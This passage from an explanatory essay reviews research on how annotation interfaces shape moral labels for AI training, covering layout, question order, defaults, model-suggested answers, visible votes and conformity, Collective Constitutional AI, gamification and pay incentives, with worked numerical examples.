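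The differences in accuracy are small (three points for offensive language and just over two for hate speech), but the predictions differ more. Kern and colleagues measured agreement between the models' predictions with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For offensive language, the four models trained on split layouts agreed closely with each other (0.86 to 0.90), while the single-screen model agreed less with them (0.68 to 0.75). For hate speech, agreement between the models ranged from 0.75 to 0.84, with no clear outlier. Layout also affected how much data a model needed. The hate-speech model trained on labels from the second round of tweets took more examples to reach acceptable accuracy.

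The layout used to collect training labels changed what the models predicted, but models were no more accurate when the test labels came from the same layout. This suggests that models didn't learn a separate idea of offensiveness from each layout, which should have made them most accurate on labels from their own. Some layouts produced test labels that were harder for every model to predict, so a developer who tests a model on only one layout could make it look better or worse than it is.

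The human labels agreed less across layouts than the models did. For hate speech, the majority labels from different layouts had an alpha of only 0.48 to 0.60. Much of that disagreement may have nothing to do with layout, since two sets of three people using the same screen would also disagree about some tweets. Kern and colleagues didn't collect a second set of labels under the same layout, so they can't say how much. The gaps in the overall percentages don't have this problem, because they compare large random groups. (Kern and colleagues left open whether language models labelling the same tweets would react to layout too.)

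### Side by side or one at a time

When two replies appear side by side, an annotator who is tired or undecided may favour the one on a particular side, but the size of this effect in moral comparisons is poorly documented. Boerstler and colleagues swapped the kidney patients' positions between sessions but didn't measure the effect of position separately.

Even a slight tendency to favor one side of the screen could decide a close comparison. Suppose 52% of annotators prefer reply A, but one in ten, whichever reply they prefer, always presses the left button. Reply A gets 56.8% of the votes if it is always on the left, but loses with 46.8% if it is always on the right. This is a particular risk when a developer compares two models and always shows one model's replies on the same side.

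Showing the replies together can also change people's scores, as it did in Bansal and colleagues' study. The trolley experiments help explain why. In Wiegmann and Waldmann's data, when one group judges Switch first and another judges Push first, Switch scores 2.0 points higher than Push. When the same people judge Push and then Switch, the gap is 1.1 points. A researcher's estimate of how much worse people find pushing than diverting therefore depends on whether separate groups judge the two cases or one group judges both.

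The better method depends on the purpose. Comparison helps when it reveals something annotators would otherwise overlook, such as a safety warning that only one reply includes. But it can also exaggerate a trivial difference, because annotators have to find some reason to choose. Chatbot users normally see only one reply, so separate ratings better match their situation if the developer wants to know whether that reply would offend them.

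### What random order can repair

The usual remedy is to randomise. In the example with the left-hand habit, A gets 51.8% of the votes on average when it is placed on a random side, so it wins, as it should. The habit now adds only random error, which narrows A's lead slightly but favours neither reply.

Randomizing the order of questions keeps the designer's choice of order from deciding the average. For example, half the annotators might see a borderline reply after an appalling one, and half before it. But the average may not match what people would say if they saw the reply alone. Switch scored 4.40 when it came first and 3.51 after Push, so a random order would give an average of just under 4. Push would stay at about 2.4, so no change in its score would offset the drop in Switch.

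Randomising the order of questions doesn't remove the order effect from any one person's answers either. Someone who sees Push first still gives Switch a lower rating, and her data don't show how she would have rated it had she seen Switch first. This matters little for a large poll, but it matters more when a single annotator decides each comparison, as in Anthropic's early data, or when a developer wants to model individuals. Two people with the same views may get different models because they saw the questions in different orders, and a developer could mistake the difference for moral disagreement.

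### When earlier answers choose the next question

Some systems can't fully randomise the order of questions because they use active learning, which chooses each question based on earlier answers. Suppose a system is learning how someone would allocate kidneys. If she has consistently favoured younger patients, another easy choice between a young patient and an old one would add little. The system might instead ask her to choose between a young patient and an older one who has waited a long time, because it can't yet predict her answer. When done well, active learning needs far fewer questions than random selection.

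Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, point out that active learning assumes that people's preferences are stable and unaffected by the order of questions, that the model can represent how they decide, and that their answers aren't too noisy. The researchers broke each assumption in simulations with artificial decision-makers, and compared active learning with asking random questions.

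- When the decision-maker changed its preferences partway through, one active method recovered quickly if there were few features to learn. With many features and a drastic change, both active methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because they relied on answers that were out of date.
- When the decision-maker followed a branching set of rules and the system tried to fit a weighted sum, active learning lost most of its advantage.
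- When answers were noisy mainly on close calls, the better active method still beat random questions. When the preferences themselves fluctuated, it did so only if the fluctuations were small.

These results don't rule out active learning for moral questions. But the simulations involved no people, and real annotators may cause a problem that the simulated changes of mind don't capture. A system that looks for uncertain cases will tend to ask about close calls, where Boerstler and colleagues found people's answers least stable. If an early question shifts the next answer, the system uses that shifted answer to choose later questions. Two people with the same views could then get different questions as well as a different order, and averaging over random orders wouldn't undo the difference.

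## Do defaults and pre-filled answers pull moral judgments toward themselves?

An interface can show an answer before the annotator gives one, such as a ticked "not harmful" box, a rating suggested by a language model, or a slider already set to a point on the scale. Suppose 40% of annotators would call a comment harmful if nothing were pre-filled, and one in five annotators on each side submits any pre-filled answer unchanged. Ticking "not harmful" in advance would lower the share calling the comment harmful to 32%, while ticking "harmful" would raise it to 52% and reverse the majority verdict.

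### Why people keep a default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes three reasons people keep defaults. Keeping the default takes less effort than changing it. People may also read it as a recommendation from whoever designed the form. And it can become the reference point for judging the alternatives, so that giving it up feels like a loss, and people tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain.

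When annotators keep a default because changing it takes effort, the label can change without anyone's moral view changing. An annotator who clicks past a pre-ticked box adds a judgment to the dataset that she never made. If she takes the tick as a hint about company policy, she may be answering what the company would decide instead of what she thinks. If she treats the comment as acceptable until shown otherwise, she needs stronger evidence to call it harmful.

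Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 comparisons between opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice, covering 73,675 people. The default moved answers by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points on yes-or-no choices. The results varied widely. In 46 cases the default had a clear effect in the expected direction, in ten it had no clear effect, and in two it moved answers the other way. The 27 points are the difference between two opposite defaults, and the difference between a default and no default may well be smaller.

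Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design would trigger each mechanism. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo, but not when changing them took more effort. The effort result is only weak evidence that effort doesn't matter, because few studies made the default hard to change.

Time pressure probably matters too. In the four experiments in *The Limits of Defaults*, defaults had more influence when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had more time. Annotators paid a fixed amount per item have a reason to work quickly.

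### Consenting, donating and approving

Organ donation is the usual example of a powerful default. Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, describe a 2003 comparison of 11 European countries. About 15% of people had consented in countries where they had to opt in, while about 98% counted as consenting in countries where the law presumed consent, including everyone who had never thought about it.

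The evidence that presumed consent increases actual organ donation is mixed. Dallacker and colleagues followed Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales before and after each switched to presumed consent, and found no increase in deceased donors beyond the existing trend. Relatives can often still refuse, and hospitals still need the staff to do transplants. *Crowding out effects of opt out defaults* estimates a 7% rise in deceased donors, which could be due to chance. The 2019 review *Does changing defaults save lives?* is more favourable to presumed consent but treats it as one factor among many.

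This evidence doesn't show that a default changes whether people think donating is right. But an annotation dataset, like the consent register, stores whatever answer is in place when the person moves on, so a default can distort the data even if it doesn't change anyone's mind.

Most of the studies in the meta-analysis also concern behaviour, such as buying products or choosing health care. Jachimowicz and colleagues describe one experiment that comes closer to stated judgment, in which people found a policy option more attractive when researchers arbitrarily labelled it the "status quo".

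### The dispute over nudges

Defaults are a kind of nudge, which changes how a choice is presented without removing any options. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 nudge effects and reported an average of 0.43 standard deviations. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data with a method that corrects for unpublished results, and the average fell to 0.04. For the category that includes defaults, they estimated 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43 and almost no evidence for or against an average effect.

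The blog Data Colada objected that an average over such different interventions means little. Maier and colleagues had already noted that some nudges might work even if the average is zero, and their reply, Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, calls the variation an important issue. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes the correction itself, which assumes that true effects form a symmetrical bell curve. If the centre of that curve is near zero, about half of all nudges must backfire, yet 91% of the published estimates are positive. The correction models attribute this gap to researchers hiding failures. But the same data could arise if most nudges do very little and a few do a lot, in which case there would be far fewer failures to hide.

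Jachimowicz and colleagues ran their own check for publication bias in studies of defaults specifically. They found that, if anything, large effects were missing from the literature, but they add that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much. It seems safe to believe that defaults often matter, but the 27-point figure can't be used to predict the effect of a default on a particular annotation screen.

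### When one option is "do nothing"

People tend to judge harm through inaction less harshly than equal harm through action, which psychologists call omission bias. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* gives the example of parents who hesitate to vaccinate a child even though the disease is much more dangerous than the vaccine.

Unlike most work on defaults, this evidence is mainly about moral judgment. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found that people tend to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than harm caused by failing to act. This omission effect averaged 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 0.77) and some signs of publication bias, and was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*,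 people rated twelve offences, each committed either by acting or by failing to act. They considered the omission less wrong in eleven cases, and gave an average of 15 months in prison for euthanasia by action and 10 months for euthanasia by omission. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* found no such effect when people made their own choices about being generous.

Suppose a survey about a runaway trolley offers two buttons, "Do nothing (five die)" and "Pull the lever (one dies)". Neither is pre-selected, but the first works much like a default because it describes what happens unless someone steps in, and pressing it can feel like declining to choose. A person who presses it may believe that killing is worse than letting die, or may just not want to be responsible for the outcome. If doing nothing always leads to the five deaths, researchers can't tell from the answers whether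 people prefer inaction or are indifferent to the number of deaths.

The Moral Machine largely avoided this problem by randomly varying which group would die if the car stayed on course. Its participants showed a weak preference for inaction. *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports a preference for a default manoeuvre in two studies of self-driving cars, with 1,638 people, in situations with uncertain consequences.

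Calling this a bias is contentious, because many philosophers hold that killing is worse than letting die. The distinction is harder to apply to a machine, because engineers who program a car to stay on course have made a choice, just as they would have by programming it to swerve. A moderation screen can label the same option "Take no action" or "Keep showing this post to users". If a chatbot refuses to tell a frightened user what to do about an overdose, raters might judge the refusal less harshly when the interface lists it as "no response", because people are more lenient towards omissions.

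### Seeing a model's answer first

A suggested answer can shift a moral judgment substantially. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), participants read advice for or against pushing a stranger off a bridge to save five others, then said whether pushing was right. The advice was attributed to either ChatGPT or "a moral advisor" and sometimes included an argument. The table shows how many of the 1,269 people analysed thought pushing was right.

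| Source of advice | After advice to push | After advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% |

Neither the argument nor the source of the advice made a significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a dilemma. Every participant received advice, so the experiment can't show how far each kind moved people from their unaided view. It also excluded anyone who couldn't identify the adviser and the advice afterwards, which probably makes the effect look larger than it would be among inattentive annotators. Advice may have less effect on other judgments. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions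 about as much as an expert's, but not in every case, and least when the decisions were based on negative emotions.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested suggestions in an ordinary annotation task, which was subjective but not strictly moral. In the study, 410 annotators labelled quotes from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines, and five people labelled each quote. Some annotators saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's labels as text, with or without a note that they came from AI, and others saw those labels already highlighted among the answer options.

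Without suggestions, a majority of the five annotators chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed. With suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. Full agreement among the five rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

Annotators who saw suggestions seem to have read them and found them convincing, which explains this better than laziness does. They took longer per quote than those without them (partly because they also had to rate the suggestions), passed the comprehension checks about as often, and mostly felt more confident.

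The suggestions may also have reminded people of labels they had overlooked. Unaided annotators applied "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotes, while those who saw GPT-4's text suggestions applied it to 19. The higher count is better if the unaided annotators missed 15 real cases, but not if the others accepted a loose reading because it was suggested to them.

Planting wrong suggestions helps to show whether people agree with a suggestion or accept it because it was already filled in, but only where there is a known right answer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check supposedly AI-generated figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions. People caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit, but only 31% of those that were wrong because they didn't fit the task's definitions. A doubtful moral label is more like the second kind of error.

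The experiment also supports the idea that people accept pre-filled answers because correcting them takes effort. When annotators who rejected a figure had to type in the right one, they rejected fewer figures, both right and wrong, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of annotators didn't help.

Two studies are more reassuring. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), annotators labelling ambiguous video accepted only 24% of a model's suggested segments unchanged and relabelled half. But they never deleted a segment, so the way the model divided the video may still have guided them. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) tested hints for annotators judging hate speech that combines text and images, and concluded that the hints had a negligible influence. Agreement beyond chance was 0.59 with the hints and 0.57 without, on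 a scale where 1 is perfect. These similar figures count against strong anchoring, which should have raised agreement. But they can't rule out a shift in the verdicts, because annotators could agree equally often while calling more or fewer items hateful.

### Agreement for the wrong reason

Developers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of quality, which makes sense when people judge independently. If three independent annotators each have a 20% chance of getting a yes-or-no label wrong, all three will be wrong 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If they instead all accept the suggestions of a model with the same error rate, all three will be wrong 20% of the time. *JABER* (2026) warns that quality checks that assume independence can treat such agreement as strong evidence and accept the wrong label.

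The same problem affects tests of models. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the majority labels using F1, a measure that penalises both missed labels and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect match. The same answers from GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

The pull of pre-filled answers can also affect tests of annotators. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) points out that if the official answers contain the same mistakes as the AI, an annotator who rightly doubts the AI loses marks. The study therefore scored its participants against a panel of radiologists as well as the original labels. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who were sceptical of AI were more accurate, so a company that dropped annotators for disagreeing with model-assisted labels could lose its most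 accurate ones. Moral labels have no comparable expert panel to settle disagreements, so a developer would need at least some judgments from people who never saw the suggestions.

Still, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a large reward-model project, reports that people working with language models produced better preference labels than people alone, particularly on objective tasks, where a model with tools can check facts. The paper also reports that many pairs were ambiguous or subjective, and questions what reward models learn from them.

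Schroeder and colleagues didn't train new models on the altered labels. But if a suggestion turns an even split between two replies into a 70% majority for reply A, a reward model that fits those choices will score A higher.

### Sliders that start at a guess

The Moral Machine's sliders started at an estimate of each user's own preference. Awad and colleagues argue that users could correct the estimate if they disagreed, and more than 99% moved at least one of the nine sliders. But the number who moved a given slider ranged from 190,862 to 581,496 of the 585,531 users, so about two-thirds left the least-moved slider where it was. Those users may have agreed with the estimate or not bothered to change it.

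Awad and colleagues also found much the same pattern when they looked only at sliders that people had moved, which they consider a stronger test. But a slider's starting point can still influence where people move it. Suppose 50 means equal treatment and 100 means always saving the young. A user who believes in equal treatment might find the handle at 80, drag it to 65 and stop, giving the same answer as a user who slightly favours the young.

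A simple model shows why the data can't separate them:

final position = (1 − w) × own view + w × starting position

The pull of the starting position, w, ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If the website's estimate matches the user's view, the final position is the same whatever w is. If they differ, a final position between the estimate and the user's view could reflect anchoring or an estimate that was partly right. Random starting positions would distinguish these explanations. If users with the same average view of 50 ended at 41 when the handle started at 20, and at 59 when it started at 80, w would be the 18-point difference in final positions divided by the 60-point difference in starting positions, or 0.3.

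The sliders and the crash choices disagreed on social status, which suggests that the defaults' pull had limits. For age, the final slider positions may show a real preference for saving the young, or they may partly count the same crash choices twice.

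## What changes when annotators can see other people's judgments?

Annotators can also influence each other's judgments. A labelling platform might show that four of five colleagues marked a comment as harmful, display their reasons, or let people discuss a hard case. Someone who sees those four votes may change her answer because she infers that the others noticed something she missed, such as a slang term for an ethnic group. Psychologists call this informational conformity. Or she may still think the comment is harmless but go along because disagreeing is awkward or costly, for example if the platform pays people for matching the majority. Psychologists call this normative conformity.

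An annotator who changes her label after seeing other people's judgments may have been persuaded, or she may only be going along with them. The new label is the same either way. Asking her again in private would help to tell which happened, because someone who only went along has less reason to repeat the answer when nobody else can see it.

### Moral judgments in front of a group

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch had people compare the lengths of lines after several actors, posing as participants, had all given the same wrong answer. Participants repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time. Kundu and Cummins (2013) used the same method with moral dilemmas, which people judged either privately or among actors. *Moral conformity in a digital world* (Bocian, Gonidis and Everett, 2024) reports that the group in that study influenced verdicts on both permissible and impermissible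 acts.

In *Online Moral Conformity*, Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn (2024) put moral dilemmas to 120 adults on Zoom. Some answered alone, and others answered after hearing four actors respond. On eight of the dilemmas, all four actors gave the answer that most people had rejected in earlier studies. Participants who heard the actors chose that answer more often on all eight, by 8 to 18 percentage points, though the difference was statistically significant on only four. Nobody who answered alone approved of killing a healthy patient to give his organs to five others, but 15% did after hearing the actors approve. In *Online Moral Conformity Revisited*, Fedorov and Steshova (2025) repeated the video experiment with different dilemmas and 104 young people in Russia, and again found significant conformity.

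Bocian and colleagues report a much higher figure, but it is harder to interpret. Their 103 participants judged privately whether people in 20 short stories were mainly good or mainly bad. About two weeks later, they judged the same stories aloud after hearing three actors contradict every answer they had given, and they switched 43% of the time. In a second study, participants in virtual reality switched 30% of the time when they thought people controlled the three other avatars and 26% when they thought an AI did, a difference that could be due to chance.

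Neither study had a control group that simply answered twice, and people change some moral answers within a week or two anyway. The stories were also deliberately ambiguous. The significance tests don't settle whether people conformed, because they check whether more people switched from "good" to "bad" than the reverse. The actors pushed people in both directions, so strong conformity could leave the totals unchanged. For a story about a disloyal cheerleader, 56 of 103 people switched, but the test result was not significant.

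### When people see only percentages

Annotators usually work alone at a screen, where the pressure to conform may be weaker. Lisciandra, Colombo and Nilsenova (2012), in *Conformorality*, found that people conform on moral norms especially when the presence of others is strong. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues report that the effect disappeared in that research when participants only read other people's answers on a computer.

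Other experiments, however, have found that a bare percentage can change moral verdicts. They mostly use dilemmas in which killing or harming one person would save several. Accepting the sacrifice because of its result is the consequentialist answer, and refusing because the act itself is wrong is the deontological one. In *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect*, Bostyn and Roets (2017) gave some participants made-up percentages for how earlier participants had answered. These participants moved towards a majority that refused the sacrifice but not towards one that accepted it. One proposed explanation is that people who refuse seem more trustworthy.

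Attempts to replicate this asymmetry gave conflicting results. Hennig and Rebholz, in *Applying an Advice Taking Approach to Moral Cognition Research* (an abstract for a conference talk marked as withdrawn), found it again when participants answered only once. When participants answered both before and after seeing the percentages, both kinds of majority influenced their answers. Fedorov (2024), in *An Experimental Analysis of Moral Conformity*, found the opposite asymmetry in two Russian experiments and conformity in both directions in a third.

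| Experiment | People | Moved towards a majority that refused | Moved towards a majority that accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostyn and Roets, two studies | 91 and 392 | Yes | No |
| Hennig and Rebholz, one answer | 242 | Yes | No |
| Hennig and Rebholz, answers before and after | 483 | Yes | Yes |
| Fedorov, first two studies | 72 and 130 | No | Yes |
| Fedorov, third study | 143 | Yes | Yes |

Fedorov suspects that a displayed majority has less influence when most people already agree with it. In his first two experiments, most people refused most of the sacrifices without any prompting, so showing them a majority that also refused could change few answers. Showing majorities that accepted the sacrifice had a modest effect, adding about one accepting answer in twelve. For the third experiment, he first checked which answer was more common for each dilemma and then displayed a majority for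 the other one. This roughly doubled the odds of a participant giving more answers that matched the displayed majority, whether that majority accepted or refused the sacrifice.

Seeing other people's judgments may also influence some people more than others. In *The effects of individual moral inclinations on group moral conformity*, Marton-Alper, Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory had people rate moral decisions before and after seeing others' ratings online. People inclined to accept sacrifices conformed more, and more often, than people inclined to refuse them. A dissertation by Wolff similarly found that opposing advice, whether from a person or an AI, especially unsettled initial decisions to accept a sacrifice. If annotators respond the same way, showing them each other's votes would change both how much they agree and which moral outlook their labels represent.

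It's unclear how much of this is learning. Participants filling in an anonymous form have little to fear from disagreeing, which suggests they are learning, but a percentage gives them very little to learn from because it doesn't include the reasons for other people's choices.

### One early vote on a real website

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested the effect of visible votes outside the laboratory. Over five months, they randomly gave each of 101,281 comments on a news site an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote. MIT News reported that the next person to see an up-voted comment was 32% more likely to up-vote it too. This increase is relative, so a 5% chance of an up-vote would become 6.6%. The effect accumulated, and the comments given an up-vote ended with ratings 25% higher on average.

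A down-vote prompted both more down-votes and corrective up-votes, which cancelled each other out. Up-votes led to herding in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news.

A higher score could mean that people changed their opinions, or only that the extra vote attracted people who were already favourable. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team separated these explanations by following the same users over time. The manipulated comments attracted more votes, but the researchers found little sign that they attracted a different kind of voter. The same groups of users gave a larger share of up-votes, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

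The forgiving response to down-votes in the earlier experiment may not hold on other sites. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, added single random votes to about 62,000 posts and 68,000 comments on Reddit, and left others alone for comparison. An up-vote raised the final score of posts by 11% on average but had no such effect on comments. A down-vote lowered the final score of posts by 5% and of comments by 37%. Reddit ranks items by score, so one vote also changes how many people see an item, whereas the site in the earlier experiment ordered comments by time. Part of the Reddit effect may therefore come from the ranking. A labelling platform could have a similar problem if it hides vote counts but uses early votes to decide which items need more review.

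Most of these votes expressed liking rather than a moral verdict, but they show how a random event at the start can affect the final score. The effect is hard to detect afterwards because the later votes are real.

### How much information is left in ten votes

Showing annotators an earlier vote can change the majority label. Suppose 60% of annotators would call a comment harmful if they judged it alone, but the platform shows everyone the first annotator's vote. Each later annotator has a 30% chance of copying that vote, and otherwise judges independently. If the first vote is "harmful", an average of 72% of later votes will be too (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6). If it is "not harmful", only 42% of later votes will be "harmful" (0.7 × 0.6), so the majority label changes. The first annotator has a 40% chance of voting "not harmful", so even with thousands of annotators, the comment has about a 40% chance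 of being labeled "not harmful" by majority vote. If they all judged independently, that would almost never happen.

Across many comments, copying raises the share of "harmful" votes on some and lowers it on others, while the overall share stays at 60%. A developer who checks only the overall share would not notice the effect.

Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of independent votes that would give an equally precise average:

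effective sample size = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of votes and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between two annotators' votes on the same item, which is 0 if the votes are independent and 1 if they always match. The formula follows from the variance of the average vote, which measures how much the average would change if the developer collected the votes again. When votes are independent, this equals the variance of one vote divided by n. Correlated votes tend to err in the same direction, so their errors cancel less and the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

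| Correlation (ρ) | 10 votes are worth | 100 votes are worth | 1,000 votes are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

In the copying example, the average correlation among the ten votes is about 0.13, so they are worth between four and five independent votes. Extra votes help less and less, because the total can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent votes, where ρ is the average correlation. If ρ is 0.1, votes from any number of annotators are worth at most ten independent votes.

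The formula measures only precision, and a precise answer can still be wrong. Suppose a comment contains a slur that only one annotator in ten recognises. If everyone votes alone, about 90% will miss it, and collecting more independent votes will only confirm the mistake. In a group of ten, there is a 65% chance that at least one person knows the word (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If that person can leave a note for the others, the group may get the label right. Making judgments visible is worth the loss of independence when some annotators can share knowledge that the others would accept as relevant, but not when annotators see only a vote count.

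### Showing reasons and talking it over

Annotators can check a written rationale, so showing them one should encourage learning over imitation more than showing a count of other people's judgments does. Evidence that people respond to the quality of reasons is mixed. Fedorov cites earlier research in which rational arguments changed online moral judgments more than appeals to emotion did. But when Krügel and colleagues gave people ChatGPT's advice about pushing a stranger off a bridge, adding an argument made no significant difference. A rationale also shows which side its writer took, and readers may adopt that side without weighing the reason.

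Discussion lets people question each other's reasons as well as read them. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues describe 2022 research by Keshmirian and colleagues, in which people who could discuss a moral problem became more willing to accept harm for the greater good than they had been individually. This suggests that discussion can do more than pull people towards the middle of their original views. It doesn't show that their judgments improved, since moral philosophers dispute whether people should be more willing to accept such harm.

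It is easier to show that discussion improved judgments when annotators disagree about facts, such as whether a phrase is a quotation. For purely moral disagreements, a developer could have several groups discuss the same case separately. If the groups start with different majorities and each unanimously adopts its initial majority's view, discussion has mainly produced agreement within each group. If they all reach the same verdict, a shared reason or a shared prejudice may have persuaded them. Asking annotators again in private some time later would show whether the change lasted.

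If annotators talk before labelling, their independent views are lost. If they label privately, talk and then label again, the developer can compare the two sets of labels to see whose judgments changed and in which direction. The labels in the second set aren't all independent, though. Ten groups of ten people who each reach a consensus supply 100 labels but only ten independent verdicts. The different results from Hennig and Rebholz's two procedures also suggest that the private first answer isn't entirely neutral.

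### Voting on each other's statements

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang and colleagues used a modified version of Polis, an online deliberation platform, to have participants vote on proposed rules written by the organisers and other participants. Before voting, participants read that their input would become rules for training a chatbot, and that the AI researchers running the process wanted the chatbot to behave in line with the public's values. In describing the procedure, Huang and colleagues don't mention running vote totals or a space for replying to a proposed rule. Participants who objected to a rule could vote against it and later submit one of their own.

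This design lets ideas spread while keeping votes more independent than an open discussion would. A participant could discover a consideration she hadn't thought of, such as the needs of marginalised groups, without learning how popular it was. But voters rarely saw the reasons behind other people's conclusions, so they had little chance to find out why somebody disagreed.

The statements were less independent than the votes, because people read at least 30 statements before writing one. Huang and colleagues supplied 21 statements at the start. They think these are unlikely to have made a material difference, since 275 statements remained at the end and mainly the earliest voters would have seen the initial set. They didn't test this by running the process with a different set. The examples clearly influenced what people wrote, because in pilots without any initial statements, participants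 were often confused and proposed things outside the scope of the exercise.

Showing participants the vote totals could have made the result less reliable. They cast 38,252 votes, an average of at most about 139 for each of the 275 statements. If seeing the totals had created a correlation of 0.05 between votes on the same statement, those 139 votes would have provided only about as much information as 18 independent votes.

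Herding could also have changed which principles passed. A principle needed broad support in both opinion groups, and the product of their agreement rates had to reach 0.723, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. A principle with 85% agreement in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.68 and fails. If seeing that the principle was ahead raised agreement by five percentage points in each group, it would score 0.77 and enter the constitution. The scoring rule protects a minority from being outvoted, but the scores don't show whether members of that minority agreed because they were convinced or because they saw that most people agreed. Later methods for adding public input to training, such as *Chain of Alignment* (2024), which combines it with expert knowledge, also depend on what participants can see of each other's answers.

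## Do games, rewards or knowing that one is training an AI change moral answers?

Before voting in *Collective Constitutional AI*, participants read that their input would become rules for a chatbot. A notice like this, like points or bonuses, shows people what kind of activity they are taking part in. Someone choosing between two jokes about a colleague might pick the funnier one in a game, the one she expects others to pick if agreement earns a bonus, or the kinder one if she thinks she is teaching a chatbot how to behave.

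### Points, streaks and result pages

Gamification means adding game features to a task that isn't a game. An annotation platform might award points for each label, count how many days in a row someone has logged in, rank annotators on a leaderboard or show them a personal result page. These features may attract more people and keep them participating, but their effect on moral answers is unknown, because no published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to gamified and plain versions of the same moral questions.

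There are reasons to expect games and rewards to change moral answers. Points for each label reward speed. A leaderboard that ranks annotators by agreement rewards them for guessing what others will say. If a result page will describe the respondents, they may choose answers that lead to a flattering or funny description. Even a game that only made people read more carefully could change the labels, because careful readers are more likely to notice that a threatening comment quotes a song.

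The Moral Machine, which Awad and colleagues designed as a "serious game", attracted visitors who made 39.61 million decisions without pay. For *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), researchers paid 2,086 online workers 50 cents each to judge 28 dilemmas of the same kind. At that rate, the Moral Machine's decisions would have cost about $700,000.

Visitors to the Moral Machine website chose to take part, so they don't represent any country's population. *What should AI see?* (2022) reports over two million visitors. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) reports only 463,675 users in the website's demographic survey, so the age and gender of most visitors are unknown. Most of those who answered the survey were under 30, and men outnumbered women. Researchers can give more weight to the older women who took part, but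 this helps only if those women judge crashes much as other older women would.

At the end of a session, the Moral Machine website showed visitors which character they spared most often and which they killed most often, and compared their preferences with other people's. Someone who learned that he had mostly killed old people could play again to get a nicer profile, or to see how the results changed if he always spared cats. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used 18.3 million of the website's comparisons from 1.3 million people. That is an average of 14 each, and a session has 13, so most people probably didn't replay. But the same average could also come from a minority who played many times and a larger group who quit early.

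Visitors who clicked at random would only have weakened the preferences in the data. If one in ten did, the weight for sparing the young would be about 0.54 among the rest, instead of the 0.49 that Awad and colleagues found overall. But if nine in ten visitors didn't care about fitness and spared fit characters half the time, while the rest always spared them to get an athlete on the result page, fit characters would survive 55% of the time. That would give a weight of 0.10, even though no visitor favoured fit characters on moral grounds. Playful answers therefore more plausibly explain the weak preferences than the strong ones, such as saving more lives.

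In five of the paid study's 28 dilemmas, participants could save everyone or kill everyone, and the researchers excluded anyone who chose to kill everyone more than once. This check catches people who answer carelessly or for amusement, but not those who answer sensibly while aiming for a particular profile. Comparing visitors' first sessions with their later ones would help detect this, because first-time players haven't yet seen their own result page, though they may have seen a friend's.

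*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* used the answers to develop a system that settles dilemmas by aggregating people's preferences. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that such uses treat survey data as a stand-in for moral facts, although Awad had said the original purpose was purely descriptive. The objection would apply to any survey, but it is stronger when nobody knows which answers people gave seriously.

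### Pay per item and bonuses for agreement

Paid annotators have less reason to answer playfully, but paying them per comparison rewards speed. At 10 cents per comparison, an annotator who takes 30 seconds on each earns $12 an hour, and one who takes 15 seconds earns $24. A developer can try to offset this with a bonus for quality, but moral questions have no agreed right answer to check against, so the bonus has to depend on something else, such as matching the majority or reference answers written by the company's staff.

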